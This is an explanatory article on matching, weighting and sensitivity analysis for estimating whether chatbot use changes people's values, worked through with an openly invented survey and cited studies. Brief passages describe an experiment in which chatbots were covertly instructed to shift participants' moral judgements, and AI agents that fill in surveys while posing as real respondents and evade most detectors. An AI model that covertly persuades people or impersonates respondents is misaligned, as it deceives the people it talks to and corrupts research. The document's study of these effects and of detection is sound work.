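# Matching, weighting and sensitivity analysis for comparing the values of AI users and non-users

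## What a comparison of AI users and non-users tries to measure

Matching, weighting and sensitivity analysis are statistical methods for estimating the effect of an activity from data on people who chose whether to do it. Matching pairs each person who did the activity with a similar person who did not. Weighting counts some people more heavily than others so that the two groups resemble each other on the characteristics the researchers recorded. Sensitivity analysis calculates how much an unrecorded characteristic could change the result. Researchers have used these methods to study how job training affects earnings and how smoking affects heart disease. They also apply to the newer question of whether using AI chatbots changes what people value.

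*AI and values* (Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff, 2024) analysed a survey of 1,025 internet users in Germany from March 2023, about four months after the launch of ChatGPT. People who used ChatGPT gave more weight than non-users to novelty, pleasure and power, while non-users gave more weight to conformity. The two groups did not differ much on tradition or independent thought. The paper treats values as something that may influence use, which is the more natural reading so soon after the launch. But the same pattern would appear if chatbots had changed their users' values, and a single round of interviews cannot separate the two explanations.

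An "AI user" here is a person whose use of AI chatbots meets a stated threshold, such as "ever" or "daily", and a non-user is a person whose use falls below it. Both groups are large, since about half of US adults say they never use a chatbot (Pew Research Center, 2026).

### What counts as a value

Values are lasting judgements of what matters or what is right. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the theory of values that survey researchers in this area use most. Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values from attitudes and norms by how broadly they apply. An attitude usually concerns a particular action, object or situation, whereas a value applies across situations and serves as a standard for judging them. "Governments should regulate chatbots" therefore expresses an attitude towards AI, and a difference between users and non-users on that item would not be a difference in values. Loneliness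 and mood, which many studies of chatbot users measure, are not values either.

Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which one action can serve neighbouring values, while values on opposite sides conflict. Self-direction (independent thought and action) belongs to a group Schwartz calls openness to change. It lies across the circle from tradition, conformity and security, which he groups as conservation. Almost everyone cares about all ten values to some degree, so people differ in how they prioritise them.

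Most of the questionnaires measure values indirectly. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explains that the "portrait" versions describe a person ("It is important to her to have a good time") and ask respondents how similar that person is to them. The scales vary in precision. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items for one value go together and normally runs from 0 to 1, averages 0.57 for the 21-item version in the European Social Survey and 0.77 for the revised 57-item version. Noise of that size affects research on AI users in two ways, because values are the outcome and prior values (those a person held before starting to use AI) are among the characteristics that researchers would most like to adjust for.

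Moral foundations theory offers a measure closer to judgements of right and wrong. It originally had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to contribution) and developed a new questionnaire with data from 25 populations, partly because the old one had performed poorly outside Western samples. Its subscales often fell short of the usual standard of consistency, and response patterns differed so much between countries that scores were hard to compare. A comparison within one country avoids most of this problem, but it still depends on users and non-users reading the items in the same way.

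Experiments suggest that talking with a chatbot can change people's answers to questions like these. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 participants rate the immorality of short scenarios on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with chatbots. For half of the scenarios, the chatbot had hidden instructions to change the participant's mind. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.1, and was about 7.0 two weeks later. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people are asked again, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out this drift as the explanation. The experiment makes it credible that AI can affect moral judgement, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use, in which nobody has instructed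 the chatbot to persuade.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It randomly assigned 200 adults either to discuss a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini or to read a fixed AI-written response, and then gave them Schwartz's revised questionnaire. It reported a temporary shift in priorities towards personal concerns. This doesn't show that their lasting values changed, and a brief conversation is little exposure compared with months or years of use. To study the effects of longer use, researchers mostly have surveys of people who chose for themselves whether to use AI.

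### Potential outcomes and the effect on users

Suppose a 35-year-old woman uses a chatbot every day and agrees that personal freedom should come before tradition. To know whether AI affected her answer, we would also need to know how she would answer today if she had never used AI. Statisticians call these two answers her potential outcomes, and only one can be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". More data cannot remove the problem, because it is a logical one.

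Holland also insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative. "The effect of using AI" is incomplete until someone specifies what the person would have done instead, such as searching the web, asking a friend, or leaving the question alone. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the comparison group also read AI-written text, so the experiment isolates the effect of conversing with a chatbot and leaves out any effect of AI-written text by itself. In a survey, the alternative is whatever non-users do.

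Although individual effects are out of reach, averages over many people are not, and Holland called the move from one to the other the statistical solution. Some notation makes it exact. Let Z be 1 for an AI user and 0 for a non-user. Let Y(1) be the answer a person would give after using AI and Y(0) the answer the same person would give without it, with 1 for "agree" and 0 for "disagree". (The notation takes for granted that one person's use of AI does not alter another person's answer.) Writing E for an average and a vertical bar for "among people with", the quantity of interest is

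Effect on users = E(Y(1) | Z = 1) − E(Y(0) | Z = 1).

The comparison tries to measure the average difference between users' values now and what those values would have been without AI. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect on the treated. It is the right target because the question is whether AI changed the people who use it. AI could have a larger or smaller effect on current non-users if they started using it.

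A survey supplies the first term, since users report their values as they are. It does not supply the second. The raw gap between the groups puts non-users' answers in its place, and the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows what this substitution costs. Adding and subtracting E(Y(0) | Z = 1) splits the raw gap into two parts:

E(Y | Z = 1) − E(Y | Z = 0) = effect on users + selection bias,

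where selection bias = E(Y(0) | Z = 1) − E(Y(0) | Z = 0).

Selection bias is the difference in values that would exist between AI users and non-users even if neither group had ever used AI. It is zero on average in a randomised experiment, because random assignment is unrelated to people's values, but in a survey it can be of any size and in either direction.

Selection bias comes from confounders, characteristics that affect both whether people use AI and what values they hold. Age is a likely confounder. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), chatbot use falls steeply with age, and younger people plausibly also care less about tradition.

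### The invented survey

Suppose that 1,000 AI users and 1,000 non-users say whether they agree that "personal freedom should come before tradition", an item that sets two of Schwartz's values, self-direction and tradition, against each other. The only other information recorded is whether each person is under 50. All the numbers in the table are invented to show the arithmetic; in the German data, users and non-users hardly differed on these two values.

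| The invented survey | Users | Users who agree | Non-users | Non-users who agree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 700 | 462 (66%) | 300 | 168 (56%) | 10 points |
| 50 and over | 300 | 138 (46%) | 700 | 252 (36%) | 10 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 1,000 | 420 (42%) | 18 points |

The raw gap is 18 points, but among people of similar age it is 10. The raw gap is larger because seven in ten users are under 50, compared with three in ten non-users, and younger people agree with the item more often whether or not they use AI.

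If non-users had the same mix of ages as users, they would agree 50% of the time (0.7 × 56% + 0.3 × 36%). They actually agree 42% of the time, so the difference in age accounts for 8 points of the 18-point gap between the groups. The other 10 points are the difference between 50% and the users' 60%.

In this invented example, the gap is the same in both age groups, so it makes no difference whose mix of ages is used to average it. If the gap were 14 points among younger people and 4 among older people, it would average 11 points over the users' ages and 7 over the non-users', so choosing the effect on users as the target would change the answer.

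### The two assumptions behind every adjustment

The calculation that produced 50% used older and younger non-users as stand-ins for older and younger users. Matching and weighting are more elaborate ways of choosing stand-ins, but they give the effect on users only if the same two assumptions hold.

One is that there is no unmeasured confounding. Among people with the same measured characteristics, users and non-users would have held the same values, on average, if none of them had used AI. In the invented survey, this means that 56% of the younger users and 36% of the older ones would have agreed with the item without AI. With X for the measured characteristics and the symbol ⊥ for "is independent of", the usual statement is

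Y(0) ⊥ Z | X.

The assumption is also called ignorability, unconfoundedness or selection on observables. It involves only Y(0), because estimating the effect on users doesn't require estimating how non-users would have responded to AI. Estimating the average effect on the whole population requires a somewhat stronger assumption that also involves Y(1).

The other assumption is overlap: people of every relevant kind must be present in both groups. If every software developer in a country used AI, no developer would be left to show what developers' values look like without it. In symbols,

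e(X) < 1 for every X found among users,

where e(X) is the propensity score, the probability that a person with characteristics X uses AI. In the invented sample it is 0.7 for people under 50 and 0.3 for older people, so overlap holds comfortably. As *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) points out, the effect on the treated does not require the opposite condition. A kind of person who never uses AI causes no difficulty, since there are no users of that kind who need a stand-in.

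When both assumptions hold, the missing average can be worked out from data that the survey does contain:

E(Y(0) | Z = 1) = the sum, over all values x, of E(Y | Z = 0, X = x) × P(X = x | Z = 1).

This is the general form of 0.7 × 56% + 0.3 × 36%.

Researchers can check overlap in the data and drop people who have no counterpart in the other group, but the result then describes only the people who remain. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) notes that estimates also become unreliable when some characteristics make treatment almost certain, because few comparable untreated people are left. No such check exists for unmeasured confounding. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the assumption of no unmeasured confounding "fundamentally untestable", since a test would require the answers that users would have given without AI.

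The two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. Recording more confounders makes it more plausible that none is missing, but it divides the sample into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, which leaves an average of about two respondents per group in a survey of 2,000. Many groups would then contain only users or only non-users.

### Why the remaining 10 points may not be an effect of AI

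Confounders that nobody recorded are a bigger concern than sampling error, because a larger sample would not remove the bias they cause. In the invented survey, sampling error is about 5 points either way on the age-adjusted gap, and a larger sample would shrink it.

Suppose that AI has no effect on anyone's values, and that the invented survey left out religious upbringing. In both age groups, three-quarters of users grew up without religion, compared with half of non-users. Among people under 50, 76% of those who grew up without religion agree with the item, compared with 36% of those who grew up with it. Among older people, the figures are 56% and 16%. The overall agreement rate is then 0.75 × 76% + 0.25 × 36% = 66% for younger users and 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 36% = 56% for younger non-users. For older people, it is 46% for users and 36% for non-users. These are exactly the figures in the table,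 so the table could arise without any effect of AI.

The table could reflect a 10-point effect with no unmeasured confounding or, equally, a larger effect on people who leaned towards tradition before they used AI. Prior values are the most troublesome possible confounder, because a taste for novelty and independence could lead a person both to try a chatbot and to put freedom before tradition.

Matching and weighting remove measured differences between users and non-users, which reduces the gap in the invented survey from 18 points to 10. Sensitivity analysis is used to estimate how much unmeasured differences could affect the result. The example of religious upbringing is a crude version of this. A characteristic that is 25 percentage points more common among users, and is associated with 40 points more agreement, is enough to produce the whole remaining gap (0.25 × 40 = 10). This calculation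 holds whether or not such a characteristic exists.

Researchers need evidence from outside the calculation to judge whether unmeasured differences are likely to be that strong. For religious upbringing, they need to know how much AI users and non-users of the same age differ in it, and how strongly it is associated with answers to items like this one. If the two groups differ by 5 points, and the difference in agreement is still 40 points, researchers can attribute 2 of the 10 points to religious upbringing. They then have to ask the same questions about income, education, personality and anything else the survey left out.

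## Who uses AI, who does not, and why

Surveys show that AI users and non-users differ in many of these respects, most visibly in age. In Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 51% said they never use a chatbot. Chatbot use fell with age, from 66% among people aged 18 to 29 to 61% at 30 to 49, 42% at 50 to 64, and 23% at 65 and over. It was also higher among Asian adults (70%, English speakers only) than among White, Black or Hispanic adults (46% to 49%).

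Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a representative panel of 12,224 US residents twice, a year apart. Men, college graduates, people with higher incomes, people in analytical occupations and people who lean Democratic were more likely to use AI. So were people with above-median cognitive ability, internet literacy and openness to experience (a personality trait that involves curiosity and a liking for new ideas). These last three differences are harder to see in a standard questionnaire. The gaps did not appear to shrink over the year, and many seemed to widen, so comparisons between users and non-users don't automatically become fairer as AI spreads.

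Openness to experience matters most here because it resembles what the values questionnaires measure. It is close to the taste for novelty and independence that makes prior values a difficult confounder.

Opinions about AI do not reliably predict who uses it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the main report on the same Pew survey, reports that adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society and them personally, although they use it most. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to lack confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly (65% against 53%), but Angrisani and colleagues found more use among people who lean Democratic.

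### Refusing AI on principle

Pew gave non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots and asked how much each one applied. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about personal information for 54%, distrust of chatbots' accuracy for 45%, not knowing how to use them for 29%, and fear of other people's judgement for 3%. The list didn't include an ethical objection, so people who refuse AI on principle had no direct way to say so. Two-thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months.

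The polling company Gallup asked about ethics in a February 2026 study of 23,717 US employees. In *AI in the Workplace*, Kemp reports the answers of employees whose organisations make AI tools available. Among them, 43% of non-users said they were ethically opposed to using AI, compared with 25% of infrequent users. Lack of access can't explain that difference, since both groups had access. Non-users were also more likely to think AI could not help with their work (39%, compared with 22% of infrequent users). The groups differed less in their concerns about privacy and security (43% of non-users and 38% of infrequent users).

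Ethical opposition to AI is an attitude in Schwartz's sense, because it concerns one technology. But it presumably draws on wider judgements about what is right, and those judgements may also affect how a person answers a values questionnaire. If so, some of the difference in values between users and non-users existed before anyone used AI. The Gallup figures don't prove this, because using AI could also change whether people object to it. An employee who objected to AI and then began using it once a month may have stopped objecting.

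Some students also refuse AI on principle, though it is easy for them to obtain. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) studied 382 undergraduates at one US university and identified a group of about 13% who decline AI for ethical rather than practical reasons.

Whether people use AI depends on their circumstances as well as their values. Where AI is available at work, 78% of employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are frequent users, compared with 44% of other employees. Among leaders, 67% are frequent users, compared with 46% of employees without managerial duties. A manager's support is less closely tied to an employee's values than a personal objection to AI is, although people partly choose where they work.

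### Likely confounders

The table lists characteristics that may affect both AI use and values. The second column follows Angrisani and colleagues unless it cites another source. The third column gives plausible links, since these studies didn't measure lasting values.

| Characteristic | Who uses AI more | Possible link with values | Does an ordinary survey record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Younger people | Younger people may care less about tradition | Yes |
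| Sex | Men | Men and women may differ in the priority they give to power or benevolence | Yes |
| Education | College graduates | Education may encourage independent thought | Yes |
| Income | People with higher incomes | Money worries may make security a higher priority | Usually |
| Occupation | People in analytical jobs | People may choose work that suits their values | Usually, in broad categories |
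| Political leaning | People who lean Democratic | Political groups differ over tradition and equality | Often |
| Familiarity with technology | People who have used other language tools (*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*) | Early adopters may value novelty | Sometimes |
| Cognitive ability | People above the median | Uncertain | Rarely |
| Openness to experience | People above the median | Close to valuing self-direction and stimulation | Rarely |
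| Religious upbringing | Not measured in these studies | May make tradition a higher priority | Sometimes |
| Prior values | Possibly people with fewer ethical objections (Kemp) | Strongly related to present values | Almost never |

Ordinary surveys best measure the characteristics at the top of the table, but those most closely related to values are mostly at the bottom. Because age and education are related to openness, adjusting for them may remove some of the difference in openness between AI users and non-users, but it cannot remove any difference between users and non-users of the same age and education.

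Ford and Ford (2026), in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, provide evidence that demographic characteristics leave much of people's refusal to use AI unexplained. They analysed 7,209 responses to a US Census Bureau survey. AI use rose with education and income and fell with age. The survey also asked whether people had actively opted out of AI, and 32% of the non-users who answered yes or no said they had. Among non-users, opting out had no clear relationship with income or education. It also had little relationship with age, except that people aged 70 and over were more than 20 percentage points less likely to have opted out than people under 30. A researcher could therefore match users and non-users closely on age, income and education, and the comparison group could still include many people who had deliberately rejected AI.

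Matching on age could raise the share of non-users who have opted out. Users are younger than non-users, so a comparison group matched to their ages contains fewer people over 70, who are the least likely to have opted out.

### What "non-user" means

Even if a survey recorded every characteristic in the table, researchers would still have to decide who counts as a non-user. Non-users include people who refuse AI, have no interest in it or don't know how to use it. The Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, asked 373 non-users for their reasons. It classed 40.5% as lacking knowledge or skills, which included not knowing that chatbots exist. The other 59.5% were deliberate non-users, who preferred not to use chatbots or saw no use for them. About 70% of the people who lacked knowledge or skills said that help with understanding and using chatbots might lead them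 to start. Among deliberate non-users, 32% ruled out future use, compared with 13% of those who lacked knowledge or skills.

These shares may not hold for Italy as a whole. People chose to take part after seeing the survey on social media or in the news, and 80% of respondents were AI users. The "deliberate" category also combines people who object to AI with people who have no use for it.

Some non-users want to use AI. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, interviewed 23 Americans who rarely or never used chatbots and found that many wanted to learn but struggled with new technology or had nobody to help them. These people may be better stand-ins for users than people who refuse AI on principle, because their reasons for not using it have less to do with values.

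The mix of non-users can change a result even if nobody's values change. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 non-users in the invented survey refuse AI on principle, and 30% of them agree that personal freedom should come before tradition. If 50% of the other 600 agree, the overall figure is the 42% in the original table (120 + 300 = 420 people). If another survey reached only 200 refusers and 800 other non-users, 46% would agree (60 + 400 = 460), and the raw gap between users and non-users would fall from 18 points to 14. The assumption that refusers care less about personal freedom than other non-users is also invented, and real refusers might care more.

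The way a study recruits people can easily produce such differences. Zhou and colleagues report that only 5% of US online crowdworkers, who take surveys and do other small tasks for pay, had never used a chatbot. In the general population, 66% had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025. A study that recruits crowdworkers will find few non-users, and those it does find may be unusual.

The threshold for "use" also affects who counts as a non-user. Pew Research Center's February survey asked "Do you ever use" a chatbot (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). By that standard 49% of adults are users, but only 24% use one at least daily. If only daily users counted as users, a third of the "non-users" would be people who use chatbots less often. Pew's question also leaves former users among the non-users. Someone who talked to a chatbot every day for a year and then stopped could truthfully answer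 no, even though any resulting change in their values might remain.

### Non-users who meet AI indirectly

People who don't use chatbots still come across AI-written text. In the same Pew survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*, 2026). Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so even if every chatbot user reads the summaries, at least 11% of adults read them without using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of non-users. Among people aged 50 to 64, 59% read the summaries and 42% use chatbots, so at least 29% of non-users in that age group read them.

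Browsing records also show that more people encounter AI than seek it out. EMARKETER's *Study reveals web users see AI everywhere online* describes Pew data on the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. AI summaries appeared in the search results of 58%, but only 13% visited an AI tool such as ChatGPT.

AI can also reach non-users through other people, such as someone they live with who asks a chatbot for advice, or colleagues who use one to draft emails. The Census Bureau survey that Ford and Ford analysed counted a person as a user if anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, so some of its "users" may never have used AI themselves. All these figures measure contact with AI, not whether that contact changed anyone's values.

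If indirect contact with AI changed non-users' values, it could narrow the gap between users and non-users. Suppose that AI raised agreement with the item in the invented survey by 14 points among users and, through summaries and acquaintances, by 4 points among non-users. With no unmeasured confounding, the age-adjusted gap would be 10 points. This would understate by 4 points how much AI had changed users' values compared with a world without AI. It could still correctly estimate how much users' values would differ if they had never used a chatbot themselves but everyone around them still had. Researchers need to say which of these two effects they are estimating. Indirect contact could also widen the gap, for example if non-users disliked what they saw of AI and became more attached to tradition.

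Adjustment can make this problem worse. In another Pew Research Center survey, 62% of adults under 30 said they often come across AI summaries, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over. The figure was 57% for college graduates and 38% for people with less education. The non-users who most resemble users in age and education therefore probably see the most AI-written text, and matching gives them more influence on the result.

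### Survey answers written by AI

Some people use AI to answer surveys. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. AI-generated answers were more alike and more positive than human answers, particularly when they described social groups. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) used language models to check survey responses and classified about 30% of the responses in studies conducted after 2022 as AI-generated.

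AI use by survey participants varies greatly between recruitment platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy with 250 paid participants in summer 2025. They suspected AI use when participants copied the questions and pasted text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

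The suspected AI users also gave different answers to six of nine multiple-choice questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces and less likely to support strict rules on data. These differences have at least two explanations other than an effect of AI on people's views. First, only 67% of suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants, so many of them may have been clicking carelessly. Second, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the comparison is largely between two platforms.

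A small share of such answers could noticeably affect a comparison of values. Suppose that AI has no effect on anyone's values in the invented survey, and that 50% of users would agree with the item if they all answered for themselves, the same rate as non-users of similar ages. If 10% of users let a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, and the chatbot always agrees, agreement among users rises to 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55%. The 5-point gap between users and non-users would come entirely from the chatbot's answers. A chatbot that always disagreed would create a 5-point gap in the opposite direction.

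AI-written survey responses are hard to detect when the AI imitates a particular person. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, gave AI agents descriptions of real respondents and had the agents complete whole surveys as those people. They scored detectors on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of human and AI responses and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Existing detectors scored up to 0.93 when AI had written answers from the questions alone, but most scored between 0.50 and 0.65 against the agents. A new method that looked for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, such as unusually uniform lengths, averaged 0.75. It caught 28% of AI respondents when set to wrongly flag 5% of human ones.

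Even that method needs several written answers from each person. It can't be used on a values questionnaire with only tick-box items, so researchers would have to add open questions or record how participants complete the form. Asking people not to use AI may help. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, they suspected none of 50 participants of using it, compared with 4 of 50 without the request, but these numbers are too small to show whether the request works.

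### Why sensitivity analysis does not cover these problems

Sensitivity analysis for confounding assumes that the survey classified people correctly, that non-users' answers show what values look like without AI, and that the answers are the respondents' own.

A sensitivity analysis measures how far a study departs from random assignment, so it cannot detect errors that random assignment would leave in place. If AI use were assigned at random, there would be no confounding, but people in the group without chatbots would still read AI summaries and talk to people who use AI. Some people in the other group might still have a chatbot complete the questionnaire. The researchers would also still have to decide whether someone who used a chatbot twice a year counted as a user.

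Sensitivity analysis can only partly deal with the differences among non-users. If a lottery determined who used AI, people who object to it would be spread evenly across both groups. In an ordinary survey, their objections confound the comparison, and sensitivity analysis can allow for that. But it cannot determine whether to compare users with people who refuse AI, people who have never learned to use it, or people who use it only occasionally.

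Ignoring these problems can also make a sensitivity analysis misleading. In the invented survey, a difference of 25 percentage points in religious upbringing was enough to explain the whole 10-point gap. If 5 of the 10 points came from questionnaires that chatbots filled in, a difference of 12.5 percentage points would be enough to explain the rest. An analysis that treated all 10 points as real would overstate the difference needed by a factor of two.

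Researchers can reduce these errors when they design the survey. They can ask non-users why they don't use AI, ask everyone about search summaries and past chatbot use, and record whether participants paste in their answers. They can then repeat the comparison without people who refuse to use AI, or without suspected AI responses, and see how much the gap between users and non-users changes.

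## Matching users to similar non-users

Matching adjusts only for the differences that a survey records. In the invented survey, age group is the only recorded characteristic, so a researcher can pair users under 50 with non-users under 50, and older users with older non-users. With ten or more characteristics, many users have no exact counterpart, so researchers often match on the propensity score, which is the probability that a person with given recorded characteristics uses AI. King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, counted more than 141,000 scholarly articles that use or mention this method, and argued that researchers should replace it.

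### Why one number can stand in for many characteristics

The statisticians Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that, among people with the same propensity score, users and non-users have the same mix of measured characteristics. In symbols,

X ⊥ Z | e(X).

Suppose that 200 young people without degrees and 100 older graduates all have a score of 0.6. By the definition of the score, 60% of each group use AI, so there are 120 young users and 60 older ones, and 80 young non-users and 40 older ones. Young people therefore make up two-thirds of the users (120 of 180) and two-thirds of the non-users (80 of 120), although nobody matched on age or education. Among people with the same score, knowing a person's age and education doesn't help predict whether that person uses AI.

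Rosenbaum and Rubin also proved that if there is no unmeasured confounding among people with the same characteristics, there is none among people with the same score. The proof is short. Without unmeasured confounding, P(Z = 1 | Y(0), X) is just e(X), so averaging over everyone with a given score gives

P(Z = 1 | Y(0), e(X)) = E(e(X) | Y(0), e(X)) = e(X).

The chance of being a user is then the same whatever answer a person would have given without AI.

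Both results are about groups, and the two people in a pair can still differ considerably. If a researcher paired the people in the example at random, four in nine pairs would match a young person without a degree with an older graduate. The user would be the younger person in half of those pairs, so the differences would cancel out over many pairs.

### Estimating the score and choosing pairs

Outside an experiment, researchers have to estimate the score. Most use logistic regression, which models the log-odds of using AI as a weighted sum of the characteristics:

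log(e(X) / (1 − e(X))) = α₀ + α₁X₁ + α₂X₂ + …

In the invented survey, X₁ is 1 for people under 50 and 0 for everyone else. The estimates of about −0.85 for α₀ and 1.69 for α₁ give scores of 0.3 for older people and 0.7 for younger ones. With a single yes-or-no characteristic, the score is the share of each group who use AI. With more characteristics, the model could be wrong, for example if AI use falls faster at some ages than at others. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) reviews research suggesting that small errors of this kind do little harm, and less harm than errors in a model of the outcome.

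Nearest-neighbour matching then pairs each user, one at a time, with the non-user whose score is closest. Most researchers add a caliper, a limit on how far apart the two scores may be. Rosenbaum and Rubin generally suggested a quarter of a standard deviation of the log-odds, and a fifth is now common. (*Asymptotics of Caliper Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (2023) points out that "caliper matching" can also mean matching each person to everyone within the limit.) Researchers must also decide whether to match with replacement, which allows a non-user to serve as a match more than once.

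These choices matter a great deal in the invented survey:

| Matching the invented survey on the score | Users matched | Matched users who agree | Their matches who agree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without replacement, no caliper | 1,000 | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| Without replacement, with a caliper | 600 | 56% | 46% | 10 points |
| With replacement, with a caliper | 1,000 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

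Without a caliper, 300 of the 700 younger users get a younger non-user, and the other 400 get an older one because no younger ones are left. Everyone in the survey is then in a pair, so the gap is the same 18 points as before matching. The matching has adjusted for nothing, even though a researcher could report that all 1,000 users were matched.

A caliper of a fifth of a standard deviation is about 0.17 on the log-odds scale. The two age groups are 1.69 apart on that scale, so the caliper rules out pairing a younger person with an older one. That leaves 300 younger pairs and 300 older pairs. If the people in these pairs are typical of their age groups, 336 of the 600 users agree with the item (198 younger and 138 older), compared with 276 of the 600 non-users (168 younger and 108 older).

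Matching with replacement keeps all 1,000 users by using each of the 300 younger non-users 2.3 times on average. The estimate is less precise because these 300 people make up 70% of the comparison group, so a few unusual answers among them count for more.

A bigger sample does not fix the shortage of younger non-users. Sävje (2019), in *On the inconsistency of matching without replacement*, showed that matching every user without replacement generally gives estimates that do not converge to the effect on users if some people have propensity scores above one-half, where users outnumber similar non-users.

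### Whom the matched estimate describes

The share of users under 50 fell from 70% in the original group to 50% among the 600 who were matched. The 10-point gap therefore applies to an older group of users than the one the researcher set out to study.

Dropping unmatched users doesn't change the estimate when the gap is 10 points at every age. In the earlier variant, with gaps of 14 points among younger people and 4 among older people, the estimate would fall from 11 points for all users to 9 for the matched ones. A matching program's output would not warn the researcher that the estimate now covers only matched users. King and Nielsen call this new quantity the "feasible" effect on the treated and regard it as legitimate as long as researchers describe which users remain.

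Real surveys of AI use have the same problem. A sample that followed Pew Research Center's figures for adults under 30 would have 34 young non-users for every 66 young users, so matching on age without replacement would leave nearly half of the young users without a match. The shortage is worst in the groups where AI use is most common, and if AI affects anyone's values, it may well affect these users differently from those who are easy to match.

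### Checking balance and comparing answers

Before looking at anyone's values, researchers check whether matching has made the two groups similar. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, which divides the difference between the groups' averages by a typical standard deviation:

d = (mean among users − mean among non-users) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2),

where s₁² and s₀² are the variances in the two groups. In the invented survey, the share of people under 50 is 0.7 among users and 0.3 among non-users, and the variance is 0.21 in both groups, so d is 0.4 / √0.21, or 0.87. In the 600 pairs it is zero. A test of statistical significance would be a poor substitute, because discarding people makes any difference less significant even if it stays the same size.

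A common rule of thumb accepts differences of up to 0.1. For a characteristic that half of people have, such as being a woman, that means about 5 percentage points. Some researchers allow 0.25, or about 12 points. If a characteristic remains unbalanced, Stuart recommends adding terms for it to the propensity score model and matching again. King and Nielsen read 230 articles that applied propensity score matching to real data and found that only 6% alternated between revising the score model and checking the balance.

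Good balance on the measured characteristics is not evidence of balance on those the survey left out. If religious upbringing differed as in the earlier example, its standardised difference would still be 0.53 even though the 600 pairs were perfectly balanced on age.

The last step is to compare the matched groups' answers, most simply by taking the difference in agreement, 56% minus 46%. Tests that compare answers within each pair come under "Rosenbaum bounds". Researchers can also run a regression on the matched sample to remove small remaining differences. Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, simulated data in which the true effect was 1 and the characteristics had nonlinear and interacting effects on the outcome. A plain linear regression on the unmatched data put the effect at 1.37 on average. The same regression was almost exactly right after matching with a caliper of a fifth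 of a standard deviation, even though it still had the wrong form.

### King and Nielsen's objection

King and Nielsen compare matching with two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomised experiment, the researcher tosses a coin for each person. In a fully blocked experiment, the researcher first pairs people who are alike on every measured characteristic, then tosses a coin within each pair. Blocking guarantees balance, whereas coin tosses alone produce it only on average. In one dataset they cite, the standard errors of the two designs differed by as much as a factor of six. Matching on the propensity score can at best approximate the completely randomised experiment, because it treats a young person without a degree and an older graduate as interchangeable if they have the same score.

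King and Nielsen also argue that, past a certain point, stricter matching on propensity scores makes the groups less alike, which they call the propensity score paradox. Researchers often tighten the caliper to get better matches. Once the scores within pairs are nearly equal, the remaining differences have little to do with how alike the two people are, so discarding the "worst" pairs amounts to discarding people at random. For example, a group of users and a group of non-users that each contain one man and one woman are perfectly balanced by sex. If the researcher drops one person from each group at random, there is an even chance that the two people left are of different sexes.

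In their simulations, they fitted 512 regression models to each matched data set. As they tightened the caliper, the models' estimates first converged and then spread out again. The largest of the 512 estimates, which a researcher hoping for a big effect might choose to publish, also moved further from the truth. The paradox appeared in real data as well. In a study of civic education in Kenya with 3,141 survey responses, the groups were less alike after propensity score matching than before it, and a standard caliper made them even less alike.

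Wan replies that King and Nielsen measured the wrong thing. Their measure of imbalance is a distance, which is never negative, so if one user is ten years older than their match and another is ten years younger, the differences add up when they should cancel. In 5,000 simulated samples, Wan found that the standardised difference, which keeps its sign, averaged close to zero once the caliper was a fifth of a standard deviation, and stayed there as the caliper shrank. The variation from sample to sample grew, as expected when fewer people remain. Wan attributes the bias to picking the largest of hundreds of estimates, which would also bias a randomised experiment. There is also no reason to keep tightening a caliper after the groups are balanced.

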